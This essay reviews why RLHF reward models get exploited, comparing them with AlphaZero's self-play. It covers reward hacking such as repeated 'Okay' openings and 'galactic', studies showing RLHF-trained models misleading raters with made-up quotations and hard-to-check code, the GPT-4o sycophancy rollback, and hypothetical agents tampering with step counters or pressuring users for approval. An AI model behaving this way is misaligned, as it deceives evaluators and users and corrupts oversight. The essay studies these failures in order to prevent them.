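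The researchers used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality. In MindEval, the policy counsels simulated patients, and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores stories from 0 to 100.

When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its score from that model rose throughout. But its score on the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and its score on the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting one reply with "Okay" does no harm, so a rater comparing two replies has little reason to object to it, and the problem shows only across many replies.

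For the repair, the researchers used a list of 20 bad habits that a language model had compiled during a separate counselling run. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from responses saved during training. The preferred response in each pair showed none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. The rejected response answered the same prompt and showed at least one habit. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it.

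The new reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one. In the new run, the counselling benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing.

The exploits in this run overlap with the earlier ones more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe them as mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists, and several of the 15 new entries closely resemble old ones, such as restating the patient's words before asking a question or offering a menu of possible answers. Other entries are new. Most of the original habits made replies longer, whereas the new list includes one-word replies such as "Night." The refit seems to have moved some exploits and failed to remove others.

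The way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to this. Every preferred response had to score well on the old reward model, so the new data could pass on any bias missing from the list.

### Penalties written during training

The researchers' alternative, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model frozen and adjusts the reward around it. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses together with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing, and it can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and the policy trains on

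r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that y triggers)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties therefore receives 0.4, less than a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it any longer.

| | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, final | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, final |
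|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize did better on both benchmarks while receiving lower scores from the reward model. At the end of the counselling run without penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize.

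The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, so its ratings could have favoured Dynalize. The researchers therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both gave Dynalize at least as large an advantage. Dynalize also beat training on the reward model alone when the researchers repeated the comparison with the refitted reward model.

### One refit is not continuing correction

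These results are weaker evidence against continuing correction than they may seem. Baldo and colleagues refitted the reward model once, on pairs that a program assembled, and then froze it for another 200 steps, or about 100,000 responses. Their result, like Ibarz and colleagues' results with frozen Atari reward models, shows that a repaired reward model can fail once the repairs stop.

Dynalize keeps correcting the reward throughout training, using new judgements of the current policy's responses. It has up to 40 chances to add a penalty in 200 steps. The judgements come from a language model instead of human raters, and they change a list of penalties instead of the reward model's weights, but their timing matches what the fresh-labels view recommends. The researchers conclude that developers need a way to discover and penalize exploits during training.

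The Dynalize runs still give the pessimistic view some support. The most common habits persisted at low rates until the end, so their penalties stayed active and the list of penalties tended to grow. Scores on both benchmarks also fell slightly from their peaks. The method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared in the policy's responses. Experiments with several rounds of refitting test the pessimistic view more directly, and Go programs retrained against one attack have later lost to others.

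### Combining several reward models

If every reward model has exploits, developers can still try to make those exploits harder to reach, without collecting new labels. One way is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The seeds changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples, so the five models made partly different mistakes.

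They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one response scores of 2.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all five give a second response 0.5. The first response has the higher mean, 0.6, because one model greatly overrates it. Its lowest score is only 0.1, and subtracting half the variance from its mean leaves 0.35. Both cautious rules therefore choose the second response.

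The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold reward model. In some runs, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization even when choosing among 12,500 responses. With PPO, the two rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

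Results with real human preferences were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, starting from five separately pretrained language models. The reward models had nearly identical test accuracies, but two built on different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. In a Reddit summarization task, summaries produced with a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble built on one shared pretrained model and to 90% with an ensemble built on five different ones.

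But some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. During training, the share of assistant answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and the Reddit summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way, so disagreement among them could not reveal the error.

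Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources ensembles need or made their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions whose members share most of their weights, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. More variety does not remove the errors that members have in common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school mathematics from the combined judgements of several language models. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

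### Limiting how far training goes

A KL penalty's protection against exploits depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are relatively common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality.

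Suppose the starting policy writes a certain response once in a billion attempts. The trained policy writes it once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, which gives a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If the reward model overrates that response by 10,000 points, the average score rises by 10, although the other 999 in every thousand responses are no better.

If the errors are instead light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring of these in 1% of its responses, it would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

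But real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The penalty also does not depend on what kind of change the policy makes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a flattering tone may require only a small divergence, so a policy can adopt it with little penalty.

Developers can also stop training before quality falls. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in the kind of small environment they studied. With language models, developers usually have to rely on an outside measure of quality. In the experiments by Baldo and colleagues, stopping at the best checkpoint would have closed almost three-quarters of the final gap between ordinary training and Dynalize on both tasks. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the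 same benchmark is used to choose the checkpoint and to score it.

Practical advice combines these limits with retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the KL penalty first, followed by an ensemble of three to five reward models and a penalty on length. Its fourth measure is to label the current policy's responses every 2,000 steps and add them to the reward model's training data. The last is to stop when the reward model's score keeps rising but the policy's win rate against the starting model has stalled for 200 steps. If the policy still finds an exploit, it recommends returning to an earlier checkpoint, doubling the KL coefficient and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples.

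## The view that human preferences are not outcomes

A third view is that the fault lies in raters' choices. The arguments so far have mostly treated these choices as correct, apart from random mistakes, and were about how closely a reward model can follow them. The result of a Go game is exactly what the program is trained to achieve, whereas a preference label records only a rater's impression, often formed after a brief look. However often developers refit the reward model, it converges on what raters approve of, and the policy learns to win their approval. If this view is right, exploits should persist wherever raters share a mistake, even when every label is new.

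### How extra labels can confirm a mistake

Let h(y) be the score that a reward model would give response y after unlimited labels from the same kind of rater. The error of the actual reward model then has two parts:

r̂(y) − r*(y) = [r̂(y) − h(y)] + [h(y) − r*(y)]

Fresh labels reduce the errors that come from stale or scarce data, but not the gap between raters' approval and true quality, because the same raters would make the same choices again.

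Suppose a question has a correct answer worded cautiously and a wrong answer worded confidently, and raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. The chance that the correct answer gets most of the labels is 40% with one label, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's lead converges to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

Optimization can turn this modest lead into a policy that almost always writes the wrong answer. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer by e^(lead/λ), which is about 58 when λ = 0.1. Counting only these two answers, a policy that initially wrote the wrong one 10% of the time would write it 87% of the time after optimization. If developers then collected new labels, found the same 60% preference and ran another round from the latest policy, the share would reach 99.7%.

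Random mistakes do much less harm than mistakes that most raters make. If raters preferred the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 independent labels would give the right ranking with a probability of 98%. If most raters preferred the wrong answer, more labels would make the wrong ranking more likely.

The same would happen in Go if spectators decided the winner by glancing at the final board and voting. AlphaZero's value head would learn to predict the votes, new games would correct its predictions towards the votes, and the program would become very good at reaching positions that look won.

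Some evidence suggests that raters' errors are biased in particular directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency between labels in two RLHF datasets. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some labels reflect no preference, because people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. The Atari annotators who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring also had a consistent bias, and it affected the reward models even though labelling never stopped.

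### Raters who became easier to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, typically of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems.

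The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific one predicted people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the general one predicted which chatbot responses people preferred on the public website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the problem's two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had mostly relied on such simple tests.

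They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The raters did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question, while the programming students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

| | Change in approval | Rater error, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
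|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. With the task-specific one, readers did worse than random guessing.

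The trained reading model made up statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, while the original model's sometimes contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater found its error because the layout was clearer. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

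Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. The two kinds of training used the same general method but different sources of reward, so comparing them gives direct evidence that the label matters.

The rewards stayed fixed during training, so the experiment does not test refitting itself. But a refit would have used labels like the raters' verdicts on the final outputs, which were less accurate than their verdicts on the original outputs. A reward model refitted on those verdicts would have learned to reward many of the new errors.

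### A failed replication

In December 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the study but found problems in its code. The code never gave the reward models the passage that the questions were about, and it cut the policy's copy to about a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o compared the short and full versions and judged that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. Without that information, the policy could still learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

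The critics reran the general reward model experiment with a newer Llama model, full passages for both the policy and the reward model, and a prompt to reason before answering. Reward and true accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. The reward model had still learned from ordinary human preferences, so training on preferences can make a policy more accurate when the judge has the relevant evidence.

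The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When the critics kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of that effect.

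The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common outside the richest laboratories, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of raters who have no time to check a long source. This is a reason to accept the experiment as a model of supervision by badly informed judges, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF resembles the experiment, so the size of the effect in normal practice remains uncertain.

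*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from another experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. On a benchmark of political questions, vague "weasel words" became about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each rose by about 4%. The benchmark results measure misleading language rather than wrong answers, so they only partly support Wen and colleagues' finding.

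### User approval and the GPT-4o update

One commercial example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. OpenAI published two accounts within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

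The added ratings may have favoured agreeable answers, and the final trial had the same weakness. OpenAI let a small number of users try the update and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and use of the model. This feedback was positive. It was also recent and about the new model's own responses, as the fresh-labels view recommends, but refitting a reward model on it would probably have made the problem worse.

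OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The company released the update anyway because trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

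The episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, may each have played a part. User feedback also helped reveal the problem. After the release, the company monitored usage and other signals, including user reports, for two days before starting to reverse the update. People can approve of individual answers but dislike the pattern of behaviour over several days.

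### Rewards from checked answers and the wider world

Where a program can check the answer, developers can leave preferences out of the reward. DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model. It used rules to check whether the final answer was correct, for example by running code, and whether the response had the required format. DeepSeek said it avoided a neural reward model because one "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). It also rejected process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of an answer. Steps were hard to define and to check, and DeepSeek expected that a learned judge of steps would be exploited and need its own retraining.

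According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models in the last stage of the full R1's training, which covered all kinds of prompts and came after earlier stages had established the model's reasoning ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, describes exploitation of the helpfulness reward model, which could lower performance on complex reasoning. DeepSeek could therefore limit its exposure to preference errors, but it still needed preferences for tasks that no rule could score. Other developers keep a learned evaluator and update it with checked answers.

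In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want to extend rewards based on results well beyond mathematics and code. David Silver led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They distinguish "human prejudgement", in which a person rates an action before its consequences are known, from "grounded" rewards, which measure those consequences. For example, an expert's opinion of a cake recipe is prejudgement, while a report from someone who has eaten the cake is grounded, even though it also comes from a person.

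"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rating actions before seeing their results limits what a system can discover, because raters will mark down good strategies they don't understand. In Go, a move that people don't understand can still earn a reward by winning the game. The paper suggests rewarding an AI health assistant based on signals such as resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor based on exam results.

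Silver and Sutton propose training at two levels because no single signal captures everything a user wants. A neural network combines signals from the world into a reward, and the agent learns to maximize that reward. Feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, then adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause alarm, the network could change the reward before the damage became severe. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

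The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent can exploit measurements of the world too. If a fitness assistant's reward depends on a step counter, attaching the counter to a paint shaker will raise the reward. A more capable agent could force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam. User feedback does not remove the problem, because an agent rewarded for positive feedback can gain by pressuring people to give it.

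Byrnes has a separate objection to the two-level design. Even if the network could set the weights of 100 different signals, it could not make a powerful agent safe if every combination led to dangerous behavior. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has described one yet.

His most extreme examples, and the claim that every combination is dangerous, assume an agent that can overpower or manipulate its users. The step counter example does not need that assumption. A step counter only approximates fitness, and the agent may be able to tamper with it, whereas a Go player cannot change how the rules score the board. Rewarding consequences instead of preferences therefore removes the rater's misjudgements but may not give language models a reward as reliable as the rules of Go.

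### Helping the raters

Developers can also try to improve human judgement instead of replacing it. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so people could judge these questions well under better conditions, although such labels cost much more than a three-minute verdict. The 72% accuracy in the replication also suggests that better-informed judgement helps, though the judge there was a reward model and the critics had also changed the policy.

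AI systems could do some of the checking by breaking a task into parts, writing tests, criticizing an answer or debating it with another model. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors. Among the studies they cite, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, but Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people with hard reading questions.

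Wen and colleagues tested one automatic aid, a probe that looks for signs of wrong outputs in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the models trained with ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

Developers could also wait for the consequences before asking for a rating. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction takes this approach, but the company announced it without results. Waiting also means that the labels would describe an older policy, so developers may have to accept less current labels to get more accurate ones. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight instead of waiting for it.

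For some tasks, approval may be the outcome. A short story has no correct answer apart from what readers think of it, so a careful reader's opinion after finishing it is close to the quantity that developers want. But a reader judging a single story cannot notice a habit that shows only across many, such as the recurring "galactic".

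## Which part of self-play does the correcting

AlphaZero's training differs from RLHF with a frozen reward model in several ways. The rules of the game supply its labels, and its data comes from its own recent games. Its search averages many evaluations before each move, and its opponent plays to win. Any of these could be removing the value head's errors. The ideal test would remove one of them and keep the rest. Some experiments come fairly close, although usually with other games or learning algorithms.

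### Evaluators that never see a result

Without game results, AlphaZero would need another training target for its value head. It could use the value head's own evaluations of later positions, a method known as bootstrapping, but those evaluations can be consistent without being correct. If the value head rated every position 0.3 for the same player, each later evaluation would match the earlier one, so training would change nothing, even though the ratings would not distinguish wins from losses. The result of a single game lost by that player would contradict all of these ratings.

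An early checkers program ran this risk. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program evaluated positions with a weighted sum of such features and learned by playing another version of itself. After each pair of moves, it searched ahead from the new position and adjusted its evaluation of the previous one towards the value the search returned. It did not use game results in these adjustments or treat final positions differently.

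The programmer recognized that the evaluator could become consistent by rating all positions the same. The main safeguard was a feature that counted the difference in pieces and had a large fixed weight, though the adjustable weights could still cancel it out. During long periods of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and it improved again only after he set its largest adjustable weight back to zero. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. The evaluator may instead have become consistent with itself while its ratings had little to do with winning. The program still became a better-than-average player, though good amateurs could beat it.

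Bootstrapping works much better when the final target in each game is the real result. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, adjusted each evaluation towards the next one, and adjusted the last towards the game's actual result. After about 300,000 games against itself, its first version matched the best earlier programs, and later versions played at or near the level of the best humans.

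However, one result at the end of a long game may not be enough to get training started. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero with a form of Q-learning. Its target for every move except the last included the network's own estimate for the next position. In three attempts to train it this way from random weights, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. The training loss stayed low, so the failure didn't show there. This is the same flat evaluator that threatened the checkers program. QZero did receive the real result at the end of each game, but a game could last up to 722 moves, so few targets contained a result.

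Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" phase in which the network trained on the game's final result for every move. All three attempts with this phase succeeded. After it, QZero went back to bootstrapping and became a strong player, which suggests that final results mattered most at the beginning.

AlphaZero can learn without using game results as direct labels. *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers) replaced the game result with values taken from the search tree, testing three versions in Connect-Four and 6×6 Breakthrough. All three learned faster than the original and ended up stronger. But when the search reaches the end of a game, it scores that position by the rules, so real results still enter these labels. The search can reach the end more easily in small games than in Go. The evaluator therefore seems to need real results regularly, but not for every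 label.

### What a real result measures

A game's result is also an inexact label for a position's value under correct play. AlphaZero makes some moves at random during training so that its games vary, but in a tournament it plays the move its search prefers. The result z therefore reflects play with occasional mistakes. Suppose a player must find ten exact moves in a row to win, loses otherwise, and chooses another move 5% of the time. The player finds all ten in about 60% of games, so the average result is about 0.2, although the position is worth 1 with correct play.

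Willemsen and colleagues show the effect in a one-player puzzle. The player walks along a corridor. Leaving on one side scores 0, leaving on the other scores −1, and reaching the far end scores 0.1. The best policy is to keep walking, but random steps make the corridor look dangerous. After 40,000 games with AlphaZero's usual labels, the program had visited one of the last squares 14 times. With labels that left out exploratory moves, it had visited that square 540 times, and only this version rated the best move highest on every square.

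Here the real results made a good route look bad, so the program avoided it and collected little evidence to correct the mistake. A policy cannot exploit this kind of error. In the two board games, labels that excluded exploratory moves entirely did little better than the other two search-based labels. The researchers suggest that random variation in the labels may have mattered more than bias in these games.

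Much of that variation arises because a whole game produces only one result. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, reduced the problem by starting many self-play games from positions saved during earlier games or searches. These games were shorter, so the same amount of play produced more independent results, and they covered more late-game positions. The modified program learned more efficiently than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

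### Thirty million games instead of a library

If AlphaZero trained on the real results of another player's games instead of its own, every label would still be true. But the labels would cover only the positions that player reached, and the value network's errors in other positions could persist.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training AlphaGo's value network first on complete games between human players and then on self-play. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share a result, so the network trained on human games memorized the results instead of learning to judge new positions. The researchers then had their policy network play itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game.

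| Training data for AlphaGo's value network | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The test error was almost twice the training error with human games, but less than 4% higher with self-play. This shows the value of many independent game results, which self-play can easily supply. It is weaker evidence for the value of on-policy data, because the researchers changed both who played and how many positions they took from each game. Taking one position per game would reduce memorization no matter who played. The two test errors also come from different kinds of games, so their difference does not measure the improvement exactly.

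Independent labels are similarly scarce for a reward model because each one requires a rater's attention. If raters could judge only a few thousand games, generating more would not give the developer more labels.

### Learning from another player's experience

Experiments in which one agent learns from another's data provide a better test of whether the data has to be on-policy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One network estimated the value of each action, and the policy learned to choose actions that this network rated highly. The learning agent never collected data of its own. It received data from a second agent, which used the same algorithm, in one of three ways:

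- In the final-buffer test, the second agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random variation in its actions, and the learner then received everything it had recorded.
- In the concurrent test, both agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only the second agent's actions produced it.
- In the imitation test, the learner received a million steps from an agent that had already finished training.

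The learner performed significantly worse than the second agent in all three tests. In the concurrent test, the gap was large in every trial, even though the two agents had the same algorithm and data. The learner's value estimates were unstable or grew without limit, while the second agent's estimates in the concurrent test remained stable. In the imitation test, the learner soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, because the network overrated them.

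Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the failures to actions that the learner overrated and never got to try. They built an algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to those in the data. In every test, it matched or outperformed the agent that had supplied the data, which supports their explanation. The constraint resembles the one that kept language models near a reward model's training responses, and neither needs new labels.

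*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) extended the concurrent test to 57 Atari games. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its own movement developed normal vision. In the Atari version, an active agent played while a passive agent with different starting weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order.

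The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the positions in the active agent's data, averaged over all the games. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overrated some actions, and the problem grew with more training. The researchers then changed the passive agent's training in several ways, mostly in four games:

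| Change to the passive agent's training | Effect on its play |
|---|---|
| The active agent's network calculates the training targets | The gap narrows only a little |
| The passive agent learns from a larger store of past data | It mostly falls behind more slowly |
| The passive agent trains more on each batch | It plays worse |
| 10–20% of its data comes from its own play | The gap becomes much smaller |
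| Half of its data comes from its own play | The gap disappears |

The last two rows are the most useful for RLHF because they suggest that a modest share of on-policy data can do much of the correcting. QZero's success also suggests this. It learned from a store of 150 million moves from its own recent games, so slightly older versions of the network produced much of its data. These results do not establish what share of on-policy data a language model would need.

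### Does bootstrapping explain the failures?

Most of these experiments used Q-learning or a related method. These methods bootstrap, which can amplify errors in a way that AlphaZero's training on final game results cannot. AlphaZero's value head may therefore fail less badly under the same conditions than the Hopper and Atari agents did.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested this objection. When the active agent's network calculated the targets, the passive agent no longer overrated actions compared with the active one, but it still played much worse. They then removed bootstrapping. They trained an agent normally, froze it and made an exact copy. The frozen agent played new games, and the copy trained to predict the total reward that followed each action in them. At first, the copy's policy was identical to the one that produced this data.

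The copy's predictions for the original's games became more accurate, but its play collapsed when it chose actions itself. The original rarely tried actions other than its favourite, so the data did little to constrain the copy's ratings of the others. Some of those ratings drifted too high, and the copy then chose those actions. Bootstrapping made the errors larger in the other experiments, but the copy also failed without it.

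This weakens the idea that real outcomes are enough on their own. The evaluator was still learning from accurate labels on an unlimited supply of new games, but it lacked evidence about its own new choices. A developer who kept collecting preferences for the original language model's responses would be in a similar position, even if the raters never made a mistake.

The danger to AlphaZero may still be smaller than the collapse suggests. The Atari network has to rate every action from the current screen, including actions it has hardly seen. AlphaZero can search ahead and evaluate the positions that follow a move, so it may detect a bad move before playing it. Agents that explored more at random also provided better data for passive learning, and AlphaZero's games include deliberate exploration.

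### How search treats different errors

If AlphaZero had no search, its results would still contradict its errors, but it would have to play a losing move to learn that it loses. Search can find some refutations in advance. It also makes the choice of move depend on many evaluations instead of one. For a move a in position s, the search calculates

Q(s, a) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

where N is the number of simulated lines that pass through the move and each V is the evaluation of the position where a line ended. In AlphaZero, V is the value head's output, or the true score if the game has finished.

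Suppose the value head gives 0.8 to a position whose true value is −0.6. The first visit adds 0.8 to the average. Each later visit evaluates a new position beyond it, and if the value head correctly gives all of those −0.6, the average after 70 visits is (0.8 − 69 × 0.6)/70, or about −0.58, which is close to the true value. But if the value head makes the same error on all of these related positions, every evaluation is 0.8 and the average stays at 0.8.

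More search can therefore remove isolated errors while selecting for shared ones. Suppose a player has 50 possible moves, five of which look good because of isolated errors and one because of a shared error. A very short search might choose any of the six. A longer search rejects the five and chooses the sixth, unless it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the value head judges correctly. The search also visits moves with high average values more often, so it spends much of its time on positions it overrates.

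The simulated opponent blocks some errors. If the opponent has several good replies and the value head misjudges only one in the player's favour, the opponent's side of the search will choose another. An overrated position matters most when the player can force the game to reach it. A reward model that scores finished responses has no opponent to steer play away from the ones it overrates.

This account follows from how the algorithm works, and the experiments test it only indirectly. Trudeau and Bowling note that AlphaZero's search improves the policy only if the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. AlphaGo offers some evidence that averaging estimates works best when their errors differ. Its search gave equal weight to the value network's output and the result of a rollout, a quick simulated game played to the end by a simpler policy. This version won at least 95% of its games against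 versions that used only one of the two. Rollouts involve weak moves but end in a real score, so their errors differ from the value network's.

### Go without search in training

Liu and Wang used QZero to test whether self-play needs search. Its single network outputs a value for each of the 362 possible moves, and during training it picks moves at random, with higher-valued moves more likely. It started without human games and trained for five months on seven ordinary graphics cards. On an online Go platform, where it played its highest-valued move without any search, it reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. It was still improving steadily when they tested it.

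The QZero paper describes QZero's strength as comparable to AlphaGo's, but it compares the networks playing without search. It puts QZero at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo and AlphaGo's network at about 2,200, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network, which trained with search, reached 3,055 without search during play and 5,185 with it. AlphaGo Zero also had far more computing power, so its lead over QZero does not measure what search contributes.

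AlphaGo's policy network had already improved through self-play and game results without search. After training on wins and losses, it beat its starting version, which imitated human experts, in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move.

Search is therefore not essential for learning to play well, though it probably corrects many errors sooner. QZero's rating is weaker evidence about how many errors remain, because it comes from ordinary games against people, who were trying to win and may never have looked for the positions the network misjudges most.

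### The strength of the opponent

A game's result also depends on the opponent. Suppose a move leaves a group of stones open to capture, but the opponent notices only 10% of the time. The player loses those games and wins the other 90%, so the average result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A value head that predicts 0.8 is accurate against this opponent, and more games against it will confirm the prediction. If the opponent learns to notice 90% of the time, the average falls to −0.8 and the same move becomes a mistake.

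Without a strong opponent, AlphaZero would still get true game results, but they would no longer expose its bad moves. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so the opponent improves along with the policy, and moves that worked against a weaker version gradually stop working. But the two sides also share blind spots. If neither knows how to punish a move, the results will keep supporting it, leaving a weakness that an outside opponent could exploit.

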